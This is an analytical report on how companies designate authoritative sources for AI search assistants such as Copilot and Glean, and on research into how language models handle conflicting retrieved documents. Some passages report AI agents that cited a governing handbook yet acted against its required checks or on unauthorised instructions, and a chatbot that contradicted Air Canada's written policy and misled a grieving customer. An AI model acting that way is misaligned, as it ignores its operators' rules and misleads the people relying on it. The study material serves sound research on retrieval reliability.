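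Vendors understand their ranking systems but generally don't know who may set leave policy at a particular company. An employee who gets the wrong leave figure can complain to the personnel office but has no practical way to make OpenAI reconsider what counts as quality. A vendor's estimate of quality may help sort routine reports when nobody has designated an authoritative source, but it can't establish which leave policy the company adopted.

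Vendors still influence every other candidate's power, because they decide who can designate sources, at what level and for whose benefit. Microsoft's mark helps only employees with the premium Copilot licence, a restriction Asböck criticises as "two-class search results". Mats Warnolf AB points out that two colleagues may get different answers to the same question depending on their licences. If a company buys licences only for managers, the signed policy will get priority in the managers' searches but not in those of the staff they supervise. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this arrangement, though it may also have technical reasons for it.

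### Central control or local ownership

The main argument for central control is consistency. If anyone who can edit a page can verify it, the wiki's author can verify a figure of 16 weeks in good faith while the personnel office verifies 20, and the badges won't help the assistant choose between them. A central team can refuse to verify one of the pages, and a short list of approved sources is easier to inspect than thousands of separate decisions. Office 365 for IT Pros adds that employees create copies by saving attachments, downloading files and uploading them elsewhere, and that until Microsoft introduced the site mark, Copilot had no way to prefer the copy in one site over a copy in another.

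Supporters of local ownership can reply that a central list may be consistently wrong, which spreads its mistakes across the whole company. A distant team may not hear that a policy has changed. If the central team marks whole sites, local editors still decide much of what the assistant treats as trusted, but nobody has given them that responsibility. Office 365 for IT Pros is positive about the feature but warns that it won't fix "a mess of digital debris", badly planned permissions or an excess of sites.

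Local owners know more and, as the arithmetic above suggests, have more time in total. They can also act on the day a policy changes. The usual objection is that they don't get round to it. According to Guru, manual verification typically reaches only 8 to 12 per cent of an organisation's content. Guru gives no source for this figure and sells an automated alternative, so the figure deserves some caution, but it is plausible that busy employees neglect the task. Low coverage is tolerable if it includes the right documents, and Guru itself recommends manual verification for the most critical 10 to 20 per cent.

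Conflict of interest is a more serious objection to local ownership, because more time and reminders don't remove it. A sales team that verifies its own forecasts, or an operations team that verifies its own incident reports, may do so promptly and still mislead everyone else.

The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. A company must decide which office has authority over a subject, and then which document currently states that office's position. The choice of office changes rarely and can set departments against each other, so it suits a central body backed by senior management. The current document can change whenever someone signs an amendment, so identifying it suits the office concerned. Records managers could keep the list of who is responsible for what, and administrators could implement it. This division follows Cook's order of functions before documents and fits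 ISO's preference for the relevant business manager.

Of the products compared here, Guru comes closest to this arrangement, because a company can assign a verification group to each collection. A company that uses Microsoft 365 could approximate it by creating a small site that contains only current policies, giving edit rights to the responsible offices, and marking only that site as authoritative. Someone would have to promptly remove each policy that is replaced, but that is easier than monitoring an entire departmental site.

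This division of labour is less useful for reports. A central body can decide that server logs outrank the duty officer's estimate of how long an outage lasted, because the logs are better evidence. But if the logging program failed that night, the general ruling would point the assistant to the wrong source, and someone would have to make an exception.

### What companies do in practice

There is little evidence about who makes these decisions. Vendors' documentation shows who can apply a mark, but an administrator who applies one may be carrying out the legal department's decision or may be guessing. How often each happens matters a great deal to the argument above, but the documentation doesn't show it.

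The *Glean End User Guide* in GitLab's staff handbook shows part of how one software company handles this. One reason it gives for adopting Glean is that "multiple 'sources of truth' sometimes disagree". The AI Engineering team owns the tool and runs it day to day. Employees who want Glean to search a new system must name the system's business owner and explain who needs it. The responsible teams then review the request for security, privacy and licensing. None of these steps establishes whether the system's contents are accurate or in force.

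GitLab also controls some forms of approval centrally. Any employee can build an agent, but only the Enterprise AI team can give it the "verified" badge that marks it as trusted for broad use. The badge applies to the agent, not to the documents it reads. Only an administrator can create a collection of documents. The administrator then makes someone else its owner, so a "Legal Service Desk" collection, for example, can have an owner who knows the subject. GitLab calls this an interim arrangement and wants to move towards more self-service.

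The guide tells employees that Glean "is not a source of record" and that they should open the cited sources before using an answer in legal, security or policy decisions. It doesn't explain who decides when two documents conflict, and one company that publishes its handbook can't show what is typical.

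## How a designation changes what the system retrieves

A designation has no effect until the search software acts on it. The software can exclude the other sources, rank them lower, search the designated sources first, or label what it finds. Products often combine these methods, and each can produce a different answer to the leave question.

### Leaving sources out

A passage that the system never retrieves can't affect the answer. An administrator can use SharePoint's restricted content discovery to keep a site's files out of company-wide search and Copilot. Permissions don't change, so employees who could open a file before still can. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the files stay in the search index, where legal discovery tools can find them, and searches that start inside the site still work.

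Microsoft designed the setting to give companies time to fix permissions on sites that too many people can open. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that it can also block obsolete material. The company in the leave example could move its old policies to an archive site and restrict that site. Copilot would stop using them, but a lawyer could still retrieve them.

Until the summer of 2026, the setting had a large gap, because users still got results from files they owned or had recently used. A personnel officer who opened the old leave policy to compare it with the new one could have made it reappear in their own Copilot answers. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that files a user had recently viewed, edited or shared would no longer appear. The notice doesn't mention files the user owns.

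Microsoft warns that overusing the setting can make Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete. If an administrator restricts the wiki because its leave page is out of date, Copilot also loses access to the wiki's instructions for claiming travel expenses, which may exist nowhere else. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, an agent that finds no answer in its sources uses the model's general knowledge unless someone turns off that option. An employee could then get a plausible leave figure that doesn't come from any company document, possibly without being told that the agent found nothing.

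Restricted SharePoint Search, which Microsoft is withdrawing, instead uses an approved list of up to 100 sites. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, added in a July 2026 update that companies must switch to restricted content discovery and that Microsoft offers no migration path. The approved list hides a new site until someone adds it, whereas restricted content discovery leaves it visible until someone hides it. A company that had approved 100 of its 1,000 sites would need to restrict the other 900 to get a similar result. Restricting a site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to take effect in search and Copilot.

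### Changing the ranking

Reweighting keeps every source in the search but multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a source weight:

score = similarity × source weight

Suppose the company gives designated sources a weight of 1.0 and all others 0.7. The table applies these weights to two questions, using invented similarity scores.

| Question | Document | Similarity | Weight | Score |
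|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is parental leave? | Signed policy (designated) | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.660 |
| How long is parental leave? | Old wiki page | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.595 |
| How do I restart the payment server? | News page (designated) | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.650 |
| How do I restart the payment server? | Engineering runbook | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.630 |

On similarity alone, the wiki page would come first for the leave question, perhaps because its plain wording is closer to the employee's. The weights put the signed policy first, as the company intended. For the server question, the same weights put the news page first, although it only reports that the server failed last week and that a team restarted it. The exact commands are in the runbook, the engineers' instructions for operating the system.

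A designated document overtakes a more similar one when its similarity times its weight is larger than the other document's similarity times its weight. If the similarities are positive, this gives a general condition for a flip:

similarity of designated document ÷ similarity of other document > weight of other document ÷ weight of designated document

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. With weights of 1.0 and 0.7, a designated document ranks above an undesignated one whenever its similarity score is more than 70% of the other's. The signed policy's score is 78% of the wiki page's, and the news page's is 72% of the runbook's, so the policy moves above the wiki page and the news page moves above the runbook.

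An administrator could fix this example by raising the lower weight to 0.75. The wiki page would then score 0.638, still below the policy, and the runbook would score 0.675, above the news page. But if the news page's similarity were 0.71 instead of 0.65, no weight would work, because it would have to be below 0.776 to keep the wiki page under the policy and above 0.789 to keep the runbook over the news page.

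The problem arises because the formula uses only a document's similarity and its source, and neither shows whether the source has authority on the subject. Wilson's point that cognitive authority holds only within some sphere suggests setting weights by subject as well as by source. The personnel site would then get its advantage on questions about leave but not about servers. Microsoft's documentation describes no such option for authoritative sites.

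It also gives no figure for the weight a marked site receives. Topedia Blog describes "extra weight" that makes the site's content more likely to appear higher in the results. Office 365 for IT Pros saw results from marked sites at the top of the list. Both could be right if the weight is large. Without a figure, a company can't calculate which of its documents will change places and has to test real questions to find out.

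### A small test of reweighting

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (July 2026), Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon of the Milwaukee School of Engineering measured the effect of this formula using 120 documents about health. They set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers and 0.90 for government sources down to 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the top five. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72 (from 24 to 36 of the 50 places).

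That is a large improvement, but ten questions are very few, and the researchers did no significance test. They also judged relevance by topic, and a source weight contains no information about a document's topic, so the weights can only have helped because the relevant documents in this collection tended to come from the highly weighted sources. In a company where engineers keep the best answers in unmarked runbooks, the same method could make the results worse.

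The collection included ten documents with false medical claims, written to resemble the questions closely. Reweighting reduced their share of the top five results only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14 across the ten questions. They took fewer places on four questions, the same number on four, and more on two. The researchers suggest that the weights sometimes pushed down harmless documents with low ratings, which let false ones move up. The system also always fills its five places, which may let in poorly rated documents when there are too few better ones.

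Even this modest reduction depended on the assumption that metadata identifies poor sources. The researchers labelled every false document as user-generated or AI-generated, which gave each one a low starting weight. They acknowledge that someone could give a false document a better label, and in their tests documents with such labels were harder to suppress. The study gives a document of unknown origin a weight of 0.35, so an AI-generated document's weight would rise slightly if it lost its label.

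The gap between the highest and lowest weights also affected the results. On four of the questions, a gap of 0.25 raised precision from 0.50 to 0.55, or one more relevant document. Gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 0.80. The flip condition helps explain this. With weights of 0.95 and 0.30, a document from the highest-weighted source outranks one from the lowest-weighted source even if its similarity score is only 32% as high.

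The researchers also tried raising a document's weight when the documents most similar to it have high weights. This made little difference in their collection, but it could cancel the designation's effect in the leave example. Suppose the wiki page's three nearest neighbours are passages from the signed policy, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the page. The study's formula would add 0.10 × 3 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.27 to the page's weight, raising it from 0.7 to 0.97. The page would then score 0.82 and return to first place, because the policy's weight is already at the maximum of 1.0 and cannot rise. Outdated pages usually resemble the current policy closely, so this step would often raise their weights.

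Weights applied after the search also can't raise the rank of a document that the search didn't find. If the signed policy were the sixteenth most similar document, it wouldn't be in the list of 15. Chat messages could easily fill the list where they far outnumber formal documents. Using a longer list or searching the designated sources separately reduces the risk.

### Searching trusted tiers first

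*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes EZCollegeApp, a system that helps American high-school students apply to college. The system has three separate indexes. It searches official admissions websites first, then collected frequently asked questions (FAQs), then online forum discussions. It moves to a less authoritative index only if the previous one gives no high-confidence match.

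The result therefore depends on what counts as high confidence. Suppose the company in the leave example used tiers and accepted any match of at least 0.60. The signed policy, at 0.66, would end the search before it reached the wiki. But the news page, at 0.65, would end the search about the server, so the engineer would never see the runbook. If the company raised the threshold to 0.70, the system would find the runbook but would also retrieve the wiki page. Only a threshold above 0.65 and no higher than 0.66 would handle both questions correctly.

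With weights, an excellent match from an ordinary source can still rank first. A runbook with a similarity of 0.95 would score 0.665 and beat the news page. Tiers are stricter in this respect, because the system may stop searching before it reaches the runbook, however well it matches.

This strictness suits application deadlines, because the university sets them and a forum post can't change them. It is less suited to questions about how admissions offices interpret their policies in practice. Liu and colleagues note that forum discussions may reveal this, but a student who asks may get only the official wording, because the official page matched well enough to end the search.

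EZCollegeApp also adjusts scores by source type and date, and instructs the model to prefer official sources. The researchers tested how well the system filled in forms and cited its evidence, but they didn't compare it with a version that had no tiers, so it's unclear how much the tiers contribute. The top tier can also go out of date, because the researchers refresh their copies of the official websites only periodically. If a university changes a deadline between updates, the system will present the old one as official.

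### Attaching a label

A label can affect what people believe after they see a result, even if it doesn't change the ranking. If the model also receives the label, it may handle conflicts between sources differently. Microsoft says one purpose of Copilot's "From your organization" label is to reduce the time people spend checking whether content is reliable, so a label on the wrong document could do real harm.

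The label's wording also doesn't set the signed policy apart, because the rejected draft and the manager's chat message come from the organisation too. When Asböck tested it, the label appeared in Copilot Search but not in Copilot Chat. Chat users may therefore get answers that favour marked sites without knowing that anyone marked them.

Copilot Studio has a separate mark for official sources. Microsoft recommends it for strictly verified sources and says people can use information from them without checking it. An answer that draws on an official source starts with a notice. However, the mark doesn't work with generative orchestration, the mode in which a model plans which sources and tools the agent uses.

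A notice at the start also can't show which sentences came from the official source. When an answer combines several sources, EZCollegeApp uses coloured badges and citations to show which parts are "Official", "FAQ" or "Community", and adds a warning to informal advice. For the leave question, similar badges could distinguish the policy's 20 weeks from the manager's "usually 24".

### When a setting is weaker than its name

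Someone who applies a designation may also misunderstand what it does. In Copilot Studio, a builder can attach sources to an agent and then use the "Search only selected sources" setting to choose some of them for a particular step in a conversation. Wong (2025), in *Generative answers node “Search only selected sources” still uses unselected sources*, reported choosing a single Excel file for one step but getting answers that still cited a SharePoint site attached to the agent.

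A moderator from Microsoft's support staff replied that this was by design. Sources attached to the agent remain available, and the setting only determines which ones the search prefers. Turning off the model's general knowledge doesn't help, because that switch doesn't affect company files. The moderator wrote that to isolate a source completely, a builder must remove the other site from the agent, create separate agents, or extract the data beforehand and supply it directly.

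Microsoft's other descriptions aren't quite consistent with this one or with each other. *Use uploaded files with generative answers nodes* says that sources chosen for a step take priority and the agent's other sources serve as a fallback, which resembles a tiered search. *Generative answers*, a training page, calls the option "Restrict knowledge" and says it specifies which sources the agent uses, which sounds like exclusion. Someone who had read only the training page might choose the signed leave policy, assume the wiki was excluded, and be surprised when the agent answered "16 weeks".

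Microsoft may have changed this since. According to a notice republished on itelio's website, from 28 February 2026 builders could filter which knowledge sources their agents can access. The stated benefit is more relevant answers. The notice doesn't mention complete isolation, so anyone who needs it should test for it.

Agents can also skip sources that a builder expected them to search. With generative orchestration, an agent with more than 25 knowledge sources uses a model to choose which to search, based on their written descriptions. If someone described the personnel site as "forms and contacts", the agent might skip it when an employee asks about leave. A careless description could then affect what the agent retrieves more than any decision about which sources are authoritative.

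### Old files and drafts inside a marked site

Microsoft's mark covers a whole site, so it can't help the system choose between two files on that site. The table shows the effect on the leave documents, using invented similarity scores and the same weights as before.

| Document | Leave stated | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced policy, on the marked site | 16 weeks | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.700 |
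| February draft, on the marked site | 22 weeks | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.680 |
| March policy, on the marked site | 20 weeks | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.660 |
| Wiki page, elsewhere | 16 weeks | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.595 |

Before anyone marked the site, the wiki page ranked first and the March policy fourth. Marking the site moves the March policy to third, but the first result still gives 16 weeks. That figure now comes from a signed document labelled "From your organization" instead of a wiki, so employees have more reason to believe it. If the model receives only the top two passages, it gets 16 and 22 weeks but not 20.

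The mark also helps old files outrank valid documents on other sites. Suppose one factory has its own current leave rule on an unmarked site, and the rule matches a factory employee's question with a similarity of 0.90. The rule would score 0.63, below all three files from the personnel site, even though it applies to that employee.

The other methods have the same weakness when a company applies them to whole sites. A tiered search would put the draft and the old policy in the top tier, and restricting the site would hide the March policy along with them. The company needs to separate the files first. If it moved the old policy to an unmarked archive site, that policy's score would fall to 0.49, well below the March policy's. Also restricting the archive site would remove the old policy from Copilot's results.

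Copilot then couldn't answer a question about leave taken in 2024, for which the old policy is the right source. Since July 2026, Microsoft has also removed Copilot's buttons and menus from restricted sites, so a personnel officer couldn't ask from within the archive either and would have to find and read the old policy themselves.

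## What models do when internal sources disagree

The model writes its answer from the passages the search system picks. Sometimes those passages disagree. For example, one might give parental leave as 20 weeks, another as 16 weeks and a third as "usually 24". Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. They also use the term for passages that contradict what a model learned in training, but that matters less here.

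An assistant can get the leave question wrong in three ways. The search may not find the signed policy. The model may receive both the policy and the wiki page but fail to detect the contradiction. Or it may detect the contradiction and give the wrong figure. Each failure needs a different fix, but an employee who reads "16 weeks" can't tell which one happened.

### When the valid document never reaches the model

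Sun and colleagues added contradictions to their collection of synthetic company documents by having a model write new versions of some documents with particular facts changed, sometimes in a different type of source. They based 20 questions on these conflicting documents. GPT-5.4 answered 18 correctly with keyword search, 16 with the folder-browsing agent and 12 with vector search. Because the same model wrote all the answers, the differences in score come mostly from the search. Keyword search found 82.5% of the documents needed, and vector search found 55%.

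Twenty questions are too few for fine comparisons. Still, 18 out of 20 is well above the keyword system's overall score, so GPT-5.4 apparently handled contradictions well once it had the right documents.

*LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested what happens when the right document is missing. It covers 80 synthetic policies on subjects such as paid time off, returns and security, each with a current document, a superseded document and three differently worded questions. Shams ran it on nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With an outdated index that lacked the current policies, the success rate was necessarily zero. But in one of the two setups, only 15 of 2,160 answers properly cited a retrieved document, so the models seem to have mostly given no usable answer, which is better than presenting an old rule as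 current.

The models did worse when the system gave them documents from the wrong session, meaning text from a different context than the question. In the same setup, 78% of these answers were wrong but had valid citations. In one example, the model answered 30 days when the correct figure was 45. An employee at one factory could similarly get another factory's leave rule, with a working link.

Models also don't reliably decline to answer when information is missing. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Sun and colleagues' similarly named benchmark, tested 13 models on 227 cases in which the retrieved documents didn't contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining to answer in 42.7% of cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in only 6.6%. If the search misses the signed policy, the assistant may well answer from whatever it did find.

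Good records can prevent many of these misses. Shams's search system reads each document's status and year and ranks current versions higher. It ranked the required document first for 89.6% of questions. Without that step, the figure fell to 48.3%, about what choosing at random between two nearly identical documents would give. But the step depends on accurate status fields, and the figure was 55.4% when Shams corrupted the metadata.

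### When the model misses the contradiction

A model can miss a contradiction by repeating one source or by mixing several. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "source blending" for answers that merge conflicting sources into one conclusion without qualification. An assistant would be doing this if it answered "parental leave is between 16 and 24 weeks" when no company document grants a range. The paper counts a conflict as identified if the agent mentions it in either its answer or its reasoning. That standard is lenient from an employee's point of view, because a contradiction noted only in hidden reasoning doesn't help someone who sees only the answer.

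Miao and colleagues measured how often models notice that retrieved documents contradict each other. They built 983 test cases from 491 real queries to company systems in China, in fields such as energy, medicine, law and finance. The documents conflict in 309 of these cases, but only 27 of the conflicts occurred naturally. The researchers had a model produce the other 282, mostly by changing facts such as numbers, dates and names in genuine passages. Models recognized 36% of the natural conflicts and 32% of the artificial ones, which was not a significant difference.

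DeepSeek-R1 recognised the most conflicts, at 44.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 42.3%, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B at 41.4% and GLM-4.5 at 40.1%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at declining when the answer was missing, recognised only 26.9%, and GPT-4.1 came last with 18.5%. Models that reason before answering often did better. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 14 points above DeepSeek-V3.1, which ran without reasoning first.

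All 13 models recognised more conflicts when their instructions included explicit rules for handling evidence, such as citing both sides of a contradiction. The researchers didn't assign these rules at random, so the cases with rules may also have been easier. But the rules are easy to add, and the *EvidenT* pilot had no rules for handling conflicts.

These 13 models date from 2025, and newer ones may notice more contradictions. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2026 but scored only the final answer, so their results don't separate noticing a contradiction from resolving it. Contradictions remain hard for recent models, at least in messy project records. With fifty retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22 points lower on questions about conflicting sources than on questions asking for a plainly stated fact, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 31 points lower.

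Giving a model more records can also make it worse at recognising questions that the records can't answer. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of records from ten to fifty, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on such questions fell from 87.4% to 74.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 65.5% to 72.4%, so a company would have to test its own model.

Shams's results look much better. When the current and superseded policies were both available, the nine models succeeded about 90% of the time, nearly the same rate as when there was no conflict. But the test made the choice easy. Each policy had one old and one new version, and the documents carried metadata about their status. The prompts also included a metadata field, which Shams has since removed, that gave each version's answer. A simple program with no language model also scored 90%.

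That last result is encouraging for records managers. If reliable metadata shows which policy is current, a fixed rule can settle the conflict without relying on the model's judgment. But such metadata may not exist in projects like those Lee and colleagues simulated, where corrections can arrive by chat.

### When the model chooses the wrong source

A model that notices a contradiction still needs a basis for choosing between the sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how the named source affects that choice. They invented both the facts and the sources so that what the models had learned about real newspapers or agencies could not influence the result. Each test showed a model two tables about a fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

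The researchers ran 7,440 of these pairs, in both orders, on 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). They chose versions of Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which date from 2024 and early 2025. To measure the effect of the source, they compared each model's answers with and without source names:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

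Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 62% once A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model has a 12-point preference for the agency.

All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. On this evidence, a document that names the personnel office as its source might have some advantage over a manager's chat message.

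Asking a model which source it considers more credible does not reliably show which one it will follow. Researchers compared what models chose when asked directly with what they did when facts conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model had a significant preference in one direction when asked and the opposite preference in practice.

#### The effect of repetition

A credible source lost its advantage when the less credible claim appeared twice. The researchers set one government source against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

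| How the social media claim appeared | Number of users | Times shown | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people who supported it. Adding a second user made little difference unless the table was also repeated, and repeating one user's table had nearly as much effect as adding another user with the same claim. In both settings with repeated tables, all 13 models favoured social media over the government.

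Company documents contain a lot of repeated text. Someone may have copied the wiki's 16 weeks into an onboarding guide, slides and meeting minutes. If the search returns all of these along with one passage from the signed policy, the wrong figure appears four times and the right one once. A label on the policy might not outweigh the repetition, because most of the models preferred a repeated claim with no source to a single claim with a named one.

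The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for a current product. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as an option, most models seldom chose it, but Qwen2.5-32B gave it a probability of 46% even with the sources named. A newer model that can reason and explain its answers might handle repetition better, but this study doesn't show whether it would.

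An obvious remedy is to tell the model to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition. The researchers tried this. It weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original preferences. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers with repetition as without it. A frozen copy of the original model supplied the target answers, and training minimised this quantity:

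loss = 0.2 × (difference from the target when nothing repeats) + 0.8 × (difference from the target when a table repeats)

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the model's original preferences, and the second removes the influence of the repeated table.

The researchers combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility. When a government source competed with a claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, which was 72.5% of its original level. When a government source competed with a social media source, the effect of repetition fell 78.3%, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

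Training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, but what the model learned carried over to other kinds of source. However, this is one small model, and its original preference for government over social media was so weak that there was little to preserve. The method also keeps the original preferences whether or not they are right. If the company newsletter misstates the leave policy and the payroll clerk corrects it, a preference for institutions over individuals would lead the model to follow the newsletter.

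The researchers note that removing duplicates would also work in their simple setup. Duplicates in real company documents are harder to remove because people reword them, and some, such as figures quoted in meeting minutes, should stay where they are.

#### Judging sources, and learning to use labels

Models have some knowledge of real sources. Yao and colleagues had five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models rank 10,000 web domains, and compared the results with a ranking based on links. They also had the models rank 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, and compared those results with the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each one. The best correlations were 0.75 for web domains and 0.90 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.53 for songs. Adding text from the web pages usually made the domain rankings worse when a model compared several sites at once.

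The remaining task had 120 yes/no questions, each with ten web pages of mixed quality. Given all ten pages, the models answered 51% to 58% correctly, not much better than guessing. When each model kept only the page whose address it rated most authoritative, accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%. Keeping only the most relevant page instead lowered accuracy for four of the five models.

This result doesn't transfer directly to a company's files. A model's training data probably includes a lot about the Mayo Clinic, but it includes nothing about the invented company's personnel site. The company has to supply that information, and the model has to use it.

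Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that models of the time used credibility labels erratically. They labelled documents as high, medium or low credibility and tested the models on news questions where three-quarters of the articles were fake. The labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%.

Their solution, credibility-aware generation, was to train a model to take the labels into account. They assembled about 15,000 examples and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that connected each answer to the credibility of its documents. A version of Mistral 7B trained this way scored 61.3% on the fake-news test, compared with 31.5% for the ordinary version with the same labels. The trained models also generally did better than models that received no low-credibility documents, because the labels were imperfect and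 some of the discarded documents contained useful information.

Training doesn't help if the labels are wrong. For their tests, Pan and colleagues rated relevance and source reliability from 1 to 3 and calculated credibility like this:

credibility = min(max(relevance − ⌊age ÷ threshold⌋, 1), source reliability)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Suppose the leave policy scores 3 for both relevance and reliability, and the threshold is one year. After two years its credibility is min(max(3 − 2, 1), 3) = 1, the lowest level, even though the policy is still in force. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two values, raising the source's reliability would not raise its credibility. Xu's half-life formula similarly underrates old policies.

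Later work has looked for ways to do this without retraining the model on labelled examples. Yao and colleagues cite two methods from 2025. Deng and colleagues modify the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input affects the output. Hwang and colleagues estimate each source's reliability instead of requiring someone to label it. Newer models may also need less help. The models in Shams's test had no special training and still usually chose the current policy, although the answer field in the metadata makes it hard to tell how much they relied on the status labels.

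A model may recognise a document's authority and still fail to act on it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents on tasks governed by a long standing document. In failed runs, the agents found the handbook, quoted it and cited the sections they claimed to have followed. Some ran a check that the rules required and then acted against the result. Others acted on a message from someone who lacked the authority the policy required. An assistant that granted 24 weeks on the manager's word would be making a similar mistake.

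The leading model still failed 63.8% of the tasks, although that was about 14 points better than the best models of June 2026. These tasks involve many steps, and missing one requirement counts as failure, so looking up a leave figure should be much easier. An agent that also files the leave request would face more of these difficulties.

### Which failures designation can fix

Designating a source as authoritative helps most when the valid document is in the index but ranks too low. Giving the personnel site more weight, or searching it first, can bring the signed policy into the model's input. Designation can't help if the connector hasn't copied the policy yet or if the employee doesn't have permission to open it.

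Better retrieval also has a limited effect if the model handles conflicts between sources badly. Suppose the model receives the policy for 60% of questions and answers 70% of those correctly. If it always fails without the policy, it gets 42% right overall. If designating the policy as authoritative meant the model received it for 95% of questions, the total would rise to 66.5%. To get above 80%, the model would also need to answer about 85% of questions correctly when it has the policy.

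An administrator can prevent a missed contradiction by limiting the system's search to sites marked as authoritative. The model then never sees the conflicting wiki page. The employee gets the right answer, but nobody learns that the wiki is wrong. If the administrator marked the wrong site, the same setting hides the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

When the model receives both documents, marking one as authoritative doesn't instruct it to look for disagreement. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that an explicit instruction to do so works better. A company could combine the two by telling the model to compare the figures in its sources, follow the designated source's figure for questions about rules, and mention any other figure it finds.

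A mark helps a model choose between sources only if it reaches the model, the model uses it, and it distinguishes the documents in question. Microsoft's site-wide mark doesn't distinguish an old policy from a new one on the same site. Marking the old file "superseded" would be more useful in that case. Repetition can still interfere with the model's choice, so it would be sensible to limit how many near-copies of a passage the system gives the model.

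Even a correct mark can mislead if the question is about the past, such as one about leave taken in 2024. Lee and colleagues included 212 questions about earlier states of the records, such as what a deadline was at 14:00 on a certain day. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 56.1% of them correctly with fifty records.

### Choosing a source or reporting the disagreement

Whether the assistant should choose a source depends on why the sources disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used five categories that Cattan and colleagues developed for web searches in 2025. The table gives the recommended response to each, with an example from the invented company.

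| Type | Company example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | "20 weeks" and "140 days" | Answer normally |
| Complementary information | The general leave rule and one factory's own rule | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions | Two managers' views on extending leave next year | Present both neutrally |
| Outdated information | The 2023 wiki page and the March 2026 policy | Prefer the most recent |
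| Misinformation | An incident report that understates an outage | Ignore the unreliable source |

Cattan and colleagues found that telling a model which type of conflict it faced raised the share of suitable responses by about 24 percentage points. Identifying the type is harder. In Khatri and colleagues' test on 406 web searches, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified it correctly 70% of the time. The best of 11 specialised classifiers reached 67% at about a twentieth of the cost, which would make it practical to check every question an employee asks.

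These categories need adjusting for company rules. "Prefer the most recent" works for the wiki page, but not if the manager wrote "usually 24" yesterday. The assistant needs the latest valid version, which it can't identify from the publication date alone. The specialised classifiers may not use the date at all, since Khatri and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect on the classifiers' results. The study's data included only five cases of misinformation, too few to show whether any system can recognise a false source.

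A fixed order of sources can cause trouble where nobody has established which source should prevail, although it would be simpler. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses agents that combine a developer's written procedures with a memory of the user's past actions. An agent that always puts the procedures first can't adapt to exceptions and workarounds, while one that always puts memory first may ignore a security patch because the user once did things differently.

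The leave question is easier because the company has settled it. The assistant should follow the signed policy, and it can still disclose the conflict: "You are entitled to 20 weeks under the policy of March 2026. The wiki page still shows the old figure of 16." Mentioning the old figure warns an employee who may already have read the wiki. The system should also tell the page's owner, who can correct it.

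If the server logs and the duty officer's report give different times for an outage, and nobody has decided which source should prevail, the assistant should give both times and the source of each. If two leave rules cover different sites, it should ask where the employee works. If two departments have each issued a rule on the same subject, it should refer the question to someone with the authority to settle it, because reading the rules won't show which department's should apply.

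There is a case for reporting fewer disagreements between sources. If an assistant attaches a warning to every answer, employees will learn to skip the warnings. Reporting a disagreement also leaves it to the reader, who is often the person least able to resolve it.

### Who paid when a chatbot contradicted company policy

The chatbot on Air Canada's website contradicted the airline's written policy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

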